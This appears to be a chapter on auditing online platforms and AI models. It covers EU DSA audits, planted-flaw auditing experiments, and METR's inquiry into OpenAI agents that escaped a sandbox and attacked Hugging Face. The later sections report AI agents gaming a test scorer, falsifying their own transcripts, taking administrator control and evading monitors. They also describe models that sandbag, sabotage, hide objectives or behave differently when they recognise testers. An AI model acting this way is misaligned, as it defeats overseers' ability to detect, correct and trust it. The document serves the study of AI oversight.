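FTI's audit of X, which ran from March to August 2024, was unusually critical. The audit team included a machine-learning specialist, and the report appears in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). Two of its findings about recommendation systems were very different.

FTI checked whether each of X's systems had an option without profiling and found that all but one, Conversations, did. X then added the option, but too late for FTI to test it properly. FTI rated X "positive with comments" and asked it to show users more clearly how to switch these options on. It isn't certain that the audit prompted the change, but the duty was precise, and X could meet it by adding a setting.

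The other finding was that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks in Article 34. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks, but never provided it. Under a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI also criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, without considering that leaving the posts up might increase the risk.

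FTI gave a negative conclusion and recommended a full risk assessment of each recommendation system and of the policy, with ways to measure whether the systems worked as intended. According to Albert, X refused, citing the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. FTI's finding led to no remedy, and someone who read only the newer audit would not know about it.

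Changing auditors is legal, and Albert notes that other EU audit rules require it periodically to protect independence. But only X and AliExpress, of the nineteen platforms in the first round, changed auditors. X moved from a firm that had judged it harshly to one that could be expected to say nothing on the same points.

### Why auditors declined to judge

BDO was following the advice of the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group said auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. In the first round, auditors withheld conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

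The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. This is a fair reason to withhold a positive conclusion, since an auditor can't be reasonably sure that a platform complied while material evidence is missing, but it is a weak reason to withhold a negative one. FTI knew that X had failed to produce a document, and nothing in the Commission's files was likely to change that. Albert suspects that auditors mainly fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. He also cites Daniel Holznagel, who has questioned whether the law allows auditors to withhold conclusions for this reason. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

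If the practice continues, platforms will get the least outside scrutiny on the duties the Commission most suspects them of breaching. Investigations can take years, and appeals can take even longer.

### What the Commission found

The Commission's later decisions allow a rough check on the first audits. The table compares them.

| Service and duty | Auditor's conclusion, 2024 | Commission's later finding |
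|---|---|---|
| X: no deceptive design | Negative, for lacking a reliable process to identify manipulative designs | Breach: the paid "blue checkmark" deceives users |
| X: public archive of advertisements | Positive on its contents; positive with comments on access and search | Breach: the archive is not transparent or reliably accessible |
| X: public data for researchers | Positive | Breach: X put obstacles in researchers' way |
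| AliExpress: assessing and reducing risks | No conclusion | Breach |
| TikTok: assessing and reducing risks | No conclusion | Preliminary finding of a breach, over its "For You" feed |
| Facebook and Instagram: assessing and reducing risks | No conclusion | Preliminary finding of a breach, over scam advertisements |

*EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the three findings against X brought a fine of €120 million in December 2025, the first under the law. Even FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, missed or underrated much of what the Commission penalised. It came closest on the archive, where it noticed that the search function might be impractical but treated this as a matter for improvement. FTI reached the same verdict as the Commission on deceptive design, but for a different reason, and its summary of that finding doesn't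 mention the checkmark. It reached the opposite conclusion on researchers' access.

AliExpress's fine was far larger, at €550 million. Corder (2026) reported in July that it was the biggest yet under the law. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had neither properly assessed the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods nor taken effective measures against it. One fault, Cyprus Mail (2026) reported, was that AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspect products. An auditor with inside access could have checked this by comparing staff numbers with the volume of products awaiting review.

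The other two findings are provisional, and the companies can still contest them. In November 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of letting its feed draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments but, according to the Commission, had not analysed them properly. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission similarly says that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged over its first four yearly assessments, while millions of such advertisements were seen billions of times. A platform can thus record the same risk every year without doing enough about it, and an auditor who checks only that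 the platform has a process may find little to object to.

The comparison is a little unfair to the auditors. They declined to judge most of these matters because the Commission had already begun investigating them, so nobody can tell what the auditors would have concluded. The Commission also has more time and stronger powers. It may learn from the audits without saying so, although in its announcement about Meta it cited other evidence, including complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, and didn't mention the audits. The record does suggest that accountability under this law has so far come from the Commission's own investigators. The hired auditors have mainly contributed a public record of each company's procedures and, occasionally, a disagreement with its management.

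*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* described in 2024 how the law was creating the conditions for a new auditing industry. Whether that industry becomes more useful depends a good deal on the Commission. It could tell auditors when they may withhold a conclusion, and it could publish benchmarks for more of the risks, as it has for the protection of minors.

### The researcher with a right to data

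The law also gives outside researchers a right of access to platform data. Zornetta (2026) examines the auditors' role alongside the law's other transparency tools, including this right, which is set out in Article 40. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data if their research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. If the regulator approves the researcher and the project, it asks the platform for the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative. A separate rule opens data that is already public on the platform to a wider range of researchers, including those at non-profit organisations.

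The researcher and the hired auditor have nearly opposite strengths. The auditor must cover every duty and can question staff and read internal documents, but depends on the platform for the fee and for next year's contract. The researcher doesn't work for the platform and chooses the question, but gets data without testimony from staff, and has no duty to cover topics that other researchers neglect. The researcher may be more useful to a fairness advocate, because with suitable data she could measure whether moderators' errors fall more heavily on one group, which the yearly audit doesn't require anyone to do. Finding out whether managers ignored a warning would require the auditor's access.

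Researchers have not always been able to use their formal right to platform data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers could no longer access X's public data independently and that X's application procedure was full of obstacles. FTI had also rated X positive on internal data, but no regulator had yet made a request for researchers, so FTI could judge only whether X was prepared for one. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that in October 2025 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access. ProPublica and the Gender Shades team had no comparable regulator to turn to if a company denied them access.

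### Separate rules for general-purpose AI

The Digital Services Act regulates services, so it covers an AI model only when the model is part of one. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties that follow from designation, so ChatGPT has not yet had its first yearly audit.

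A separate law, the AI Act of 2024, covers the models themselves. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Their developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code always requires them to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, though developers must also consider other large-scale risks, including those to fundamental rights.

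Developers who sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for these risks, in addition to their own testing. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Unlike a platform's auditor, the evaluators don't have to give a public opinion on whether the company met each of its duties. The code gives safety advocates closer scrutiny of the dangers they worry about most, but it offers fairness and accountability advocates less than the Digital Services Act does.

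Signing is voluntary, unlike the audits Illinois requires, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

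## An experiment in which auditors searched for a planted flaw

The outside evaluators in Europe's code of practice are supposed to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could itself escape human control. Testing can't provide the guarantee safety advocates would like, partly because of arithmetic and partly because a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Since 2025, researchers have been deliberately training flaws into models and asking auditors to find them, to measure how much auditors miss.

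### What a clean record allows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the queries it receives. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians ask which value of p would give such a record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three for clean trials. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 failures a day for a model that people use a million times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't establish that. The auditor would need three million clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day, and about 1.1 billion to bring it down to one a year.

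Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their earlier paper on a requirement that some aircraft equipment fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing could show this only after three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. They had concluded that such systems could enter service only with limited confidence, or not at all, unless someone accepted a weaker requirement. They considered that a political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise by stretching the technical evidence.

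Cheap computing has since made enormous simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the question then becomes whether the test equipment and the check for failures are reliable. The same question arises in testing language models. An auditor can send a model a million queries but can't read all the answers, so another model usually marks them, and any failure it misses counts as a pass.

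### Rare events and deliberate misuse

The rule of three also requires the tests to be a random sample of real use. Even then, a small sample will probably miss the rarest situations. If a dangerous kind of conversation comes up once in ten million conversations, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03% chance of including one.

The assumption doesn't hold for attackers, who can repeat a query as often as they like. A query that gets a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries will look safe in most tests, but someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting that answer at least once.

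Auditors can search for failures deliberately, as attackers do, but then they can't say how common the failures are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged caution about the frequencies from one such search of its own, because it had aimed the search at interesting failures and tailored many scenarios to particular models.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. They estimated how likely each query was to produce the bad answer each time it was sent, rather than recording only whether it failed. They then looked at how the highest probability in a sample rises as the sample grows. With every tenfold increase in queries, the logarithm of that probability shrank toward zero by about the same factor.

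Suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a dangerous answer one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 gets one 1 time in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from -6 to -4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 100,000 will get a dangerous answer about 1 time in 60. A tester can make this forecast without ever having seen a dangerous answer. For most of their experiments, the researchers calculated such small probabilities from the probabilities the model assigns to words, which requires slightly more than black-box access.

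Researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But they assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the tested ones, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's refusals. The method is therefore useful for estimating risk at larger scale, but much less so when an attacker is inventive.

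### The planted aim

When an auditor finds nothing, either the model is sound or the auditor has missed something. Researchers can tell which only if they already know whether the model has a flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it.

The planted aim was based on a real weakness in how developers train chatbots. Developers often use a reward model, a second program that scores answers in place of human judges. If the reward model has quirks, the chatbot can learn to give answers that score well instead of answers that serve the user. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents describing 52 quirks and trained the chatbot on them. They then trained it to act on the quirks and not to reveal why.

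In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the experiment with a freely available model. Their model added film recommendations to unrelated answers, wrote numbers with needless decimals and urged people to vote. Both research groups left a few quirks out of the later training. The rebuilt model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

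Three of the four teams in the original game found the aim. That is a good result, but with so few teams, it is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

The difference affects how much a clean audit should reassure readers. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden flaw and auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 75% of flaws, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 1.3%. If they catch 20%, it lowers the chance only to about 4%.

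The game was also easier than a real audit in some respects. There was something to find, so a team with no result had good reason to keep looking, whereas a real auditor has to decide when to stop. The training data included documents describing the quirks the teams were looking for, which real developers are unlikely to leave. The game also included no sound models, so it could not measure false alarms.

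The methods that worked on one model did not always work on the next. Marks and colleagues had some success with unusual prompts. For example, when they asked the model to continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% of samples revealed something about its quirks. The same prompt revealed almost nothing with the rebuilt model. They learned more from that model's internals. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many signals that people can try to label, they found one signal that switched on when the model exploited a quirk. But the signal also responded to chemistry terms, so an auditor who did not already know the quirks, as the researchers did, might have overlooked it.

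### AI agents as auditors

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers want. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents replay the 2025 game with chat, a search tool for the training data and tools for examining the model's internals. A single agent found the aim 13% of the time. Agents tended to fix on an early theory, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The search tool and the tools for examining internals were key to finding the aim.

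This is decent evidence that inside access helps auditors, although the researchers tested their agents on the same game they had used to develop them, which may have inflated the results.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test with less encouraging results. It used 56 models, each built with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough to succeed. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat by more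 than 2.1 percentage points.

Often the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A tool that examined the model's internals found signals related to competitive programming, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools led agents to false conclusions. One tool pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, but this made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

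These results are evidence against some uses of inside access, but not all. None of the tools let the agent search the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier game. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by today's standards, and a stronger model might use the same tools better.

### False alarms

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could both detect flawed models and clear sound ones. Auditors need both abilities to be useful, because one who accused every model would never miss a flaw. The researchers came from Anthropic, the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Sandbagging means that a model performs below its real ability in a test, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

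One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. Another team of three or four people had 160 working hours to identify which ones did, using test records, their own prompts and the models' internals. They caught one of the sandbagging models but missed the other, and they wrongly accused all three sound models, whose harmless oddities had looked suspicious.

The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models further. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly. A single worked example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. However, some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

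The restored performance may matter more to a decision about release than the auditors' verdict. A company that wants to know whether a model can help with a weapon needs to measure the model's full ability, and can do that without knowing why an earlier score was low. But the method that restored performance may not work on a model that began sandbagging without being trained to, and Taylor and colleagues had only one auditing team and a handful of models.

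Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had more success with an easier case. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An Anthropic researcher working with an AI auditing agent correctly distinguished these from two sound models within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two but left them out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found them by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

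| Experiment | Auditors | Main means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | Four human teams | Several auditing methods | Three teams found the hidden aim |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2025 | AI agents | Chat, training-data search, internal tools | Found the same aim 13% of the time alone, 42% when pooled |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2025 | One human team | Prompts and internal tools, then further training | One of five models judged correctly, then two of five |
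| Treutlein and colleagues, 2026 | One person with an AI agent | Black-box tests | All five models judged correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | AI agent | Chat, plus one extra tool at a time | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

The percentages are not comparable across rows because the flaws and the rules for winning differed. Anthropic's staff or research fellows took part in every experiment, so the experiments test auditing methods but provide little evidence of how an outsider would fare at a company that didn't want a flaw found.

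### The case for inside access

Casper and colleagues argued for inside access in 2024, before any of these games. With access to a model's internals, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Further training can bring back dangerous abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Company documents show which shortcuts the developer took and which problems it has already tested for, so the auditor can look for others.

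Casper and colleagues also think inside access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. Outside tests can only collect examples in which it didn't. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence, because the model would have nothing to adapt to. They concede, though, that the methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

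The main objection is that a model could leak, and someone who obtains a copy can strip out its safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work in secure rooms on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do at the sites they visit, or run their tests remotely without receiving a copy of the model. They argue that, with suitable contracts, auditors need not pose a greater risk than the company's own employees. Their argument is persuasive for on-site work, but they admit that nobody has yet designed a remote system that is both secure and flexible enough for every test.

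Cost is a harder objection to answer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, and there are few such experts. Black-box tests are much cheaper, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the same test works on any system, however its maker built it.

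In the planted-flaw experiments, searching the training data and training the model further have worked best so far. Reading the model's internals has helped auditors in some cases and misled them in others. Outside reviewers usually have to negotiate their access with the company, and those who can't get everything should probably ask for the training data and the ability to train the model further.

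### Models that recognise a test or a tester

An audit is useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would elsewhere. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that capable models can recognise some tests and suppress misbehaviour during them. If so, even a long record without failures is weak evidence, because the rule of three bounds the failure rate only under test conditions.

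The paper proposes a check that requires access to the model's internals. Auditors would train a simple classifier to tell tests from real use, using only the model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the model has that information available, whether or not it has acted on it yet.

Auditors can also make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an AI auditor the instructions, tools and code that a model would encounter in real programming work. This raised the tests' score for passing as real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, so in this case little cheating had gone undetected because the earlier tests were less realistic.

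A model may also respond to who is testing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows the model a logged-in user's email address. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of what models do with such information. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and another quarter were invented people with the same employers. The rest were celebrities and invented members of the public.

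On average, the well-known AI figures made a small difference compared with members of the public:

- The model's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said it would fell by 1.4 percentage points.
- Its estimate of its chance of solving a hard problem fell by 1.5 points.
- The grades it gave to other answers fell by 0.11 points out of 10.
- It reasoned before answering 4 points more often, on the questions about its own behaviour.

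Some individuals made a much larger difference. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the first figure was 5 points. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to treat Emily Bender's that way. The invented employees changed the results in the same direction as their famous colleagues, but by less, so an employer's name seems to have some effect by itself.

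The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, 16 of them significantly. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases but still changed their behaviour, so the effect is harder for an auditor to notice.

None of this shows that a model has deceived an auditor. Most of the measures are statements about what the model would do, and the researchers expanded only tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. In one task they dropped, the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating, and identity made no detectable difference. But auditors often work for organisations that models recognise, and tests with invented names and companies may miss behaviour that appears only with real ones.

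Specialists disagree about the remedy. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking", which means examining real use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objected that this doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. His objection seems decisive for severe harm, because safety advocates want to prevent the first disaster, and a sample of real use can reveal it only afterwards. Sampling is more useful for checking whether ordinary behaviour matches the test results.

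### Which of these problems affect fairness audits

A fairness auditor compares groups, so the limits on what testing can prove matter mainly when a group is small. If a system makes no mistakes about 30 members of a minority, its error rate for that group could still be about 10%, by the rule of three.

Unrealistic tests are as much of a problem for fairness as for safety, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added realistic details to their hiring tests. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning, which may show up with other applicants. A paired test works only if the system can't detect the test. A model that detected two CVs differing only in the name could treat that pair alike and other applicants unequally.

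A model that responds differently depending on who is asking may also be discriminating. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara varied users' English proficiency, education and country of origin to see whether models became less accurate or refused more often. An auditor has to think of the right trait to vary, and AuditBench shows how easy it is to miss. In one of its planted behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and the internal tools didn't help. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some models, because the imagined users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

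Chiodo's remedy suits fairness audits better than safety audits, since unequal treatment usually happens often enough to show up in a sample of real use. ProPublica audited COMPAS this way. It would be harder with a chatbot, because the company seldom knows its users' race and may not know their sex.

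## METR's reviews inside AI companies

To study how models behave in real use, an auditor needs records that only the company holds. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, obtained such records twice in 2026. In May it published its Frontier Risk Report, on whether AI agents working inside four large companies could escape human control. In August two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an inquiry into an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on another company. METR cannot compel a company to do anything, so it saw only what the companies agreed to show it, and it needed their approval to publish anything they had not already made public.

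### The Frontier Risk Report

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, such as how the companies used those models internally. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately inside the company running them. It concluded that agents were plausibly able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without people knowing. This kind of claim is easier to support than the guarantee safety advocates would like, because a few convincing demonstrations are enough.

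David Rein worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses. He found that agents had wide permissions, some cloud computing jobs ran outside the monitoring, and the monitors were trivial to get around. But he found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process, so they couldn't do meaningful damage for now (Wiblin, 2026, *Landmark new METR report*).

That reassurance did not last long. Wiblin recorded the discussion in mid-May, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the attack until a week after it ended, although they were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense because OpenAI had started them itself. METR had done its assessment in February and March, and a review of the models a company has in March can't establish the safety of the ones it is testing in July. METR ran a second exercise from August to October, according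 to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. The arrangement made it possible to study four competitors, none of which would want the others to read its secrets, but readers can't compare the public report with the private ones. The main conclusion in METR's summary is about AI companies in general, so it can warn legislators but isn't specific enough to hold any one company to account.

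### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its systems.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

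OpenAI set the period for the inquiry, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The scope also excluded three questions that METR had previously said an inquiry of this kind could cover: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

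### Getting a complete set of records

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and part of a message board the agents had set up to communicate. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full message board, but the full board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

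On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had used the board. They traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in that set. Given the sample size, the true share could be lower, but it is unlikely to be much below 95%.

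The additional visits changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had published after the planned two days, they would have missed this and most of the activity.

Other auditors could use the same check. As in Amsterdam, the outside investigators depended on records from the organisation they were examining, but here they had two sets and could compare them. OpenAI could still have withheld something from both. It said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

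The agents' tampering was harder to deal with. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, misstated what the agent had run or what it had got back. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique, but skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

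The investigators also had far too much to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They left most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that nobody caught for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had given an innocent-looking label to a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators saw no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A rival company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to give it the transcripts.

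The investigators couldn't run their own tests on the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

### What OpenAI could remove

The agreement let the investigators describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, which readers would want to know when trying to work out why the agents misbehaved.

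The published report marks cuts where they occur, and a statement on its first page says that, apart from these, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Other auditors should include the same statement. If a company removes something important and won't let the auditor acknowledge the cut, the auditor can at least change the statement so that readers know something is missing.

Beyond deletions, OpenAI influenced the report by commenting on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. In response, the investigators made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They were also conscious that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say these considerations affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, but they stand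 by their substantive conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, but readers can't tell which passages were affected.

### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as the inquiry. OpenAI had used the investigators' work in its analysis, but they had not seen the report and did not check its claims. The table compares the report with the inquiry.

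| Topic | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, nearly all of it from 7 July | May to late July |
| Models in the attack | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | The same |
| Agents' main aim | To find out how the test was scored | To solve the test's tasks |
| Staff's response to earlier warnings | Out of scope | Several warnings, none of which prevented the attack |
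| Attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | Out of scope | Agents gained administrator control of a cluster of computers |
| Safeguards used in public products | Out of scope, though they would probably have blocked many of the actions | They would have detected the behaviour as unsafe |

OpenAI and the investigators disagree about the agents' motives. OpenAI says the attack was a by-product of agents trying to solve their tasks, and that they went to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold solutions. The investigators found that many agents had concluded, often correctly, that their tasks were impossible. These agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, an AI classifier detected an interest in the scoring system in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' work in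 89. It labelled the scoring system as the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap. The difference still matters to safety advocates, because a method for deceiving the scorer could spoil many test results, not just the one affected by a stolen answer.

OpenAI's report reveals much more about OpenAI. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another such board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after a system failure, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software that supplied their tools. OpenAI took the software offline, made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on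 the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

The June alert and the July failure both happened during the period the inquiry covered, but none of its seven questions was about what staff had done. The outsiders therefore gave the fuller account of the agents' reasoning, while the evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself, which decided how much of it to publish. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers.

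### Whether a review by permission is independent

Longpre and colleagues objected to AI companies' researcher-access programmes because the company chooses who gets access. The objection applies more strongly to this inquiry, because OpenAI also set the dates, supplied all the records and edited the result. METR refuses payment, so it avoids the problem ORCAA had with HireVue, but it needs access almost as much as a commercial auditor needs fees. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download.

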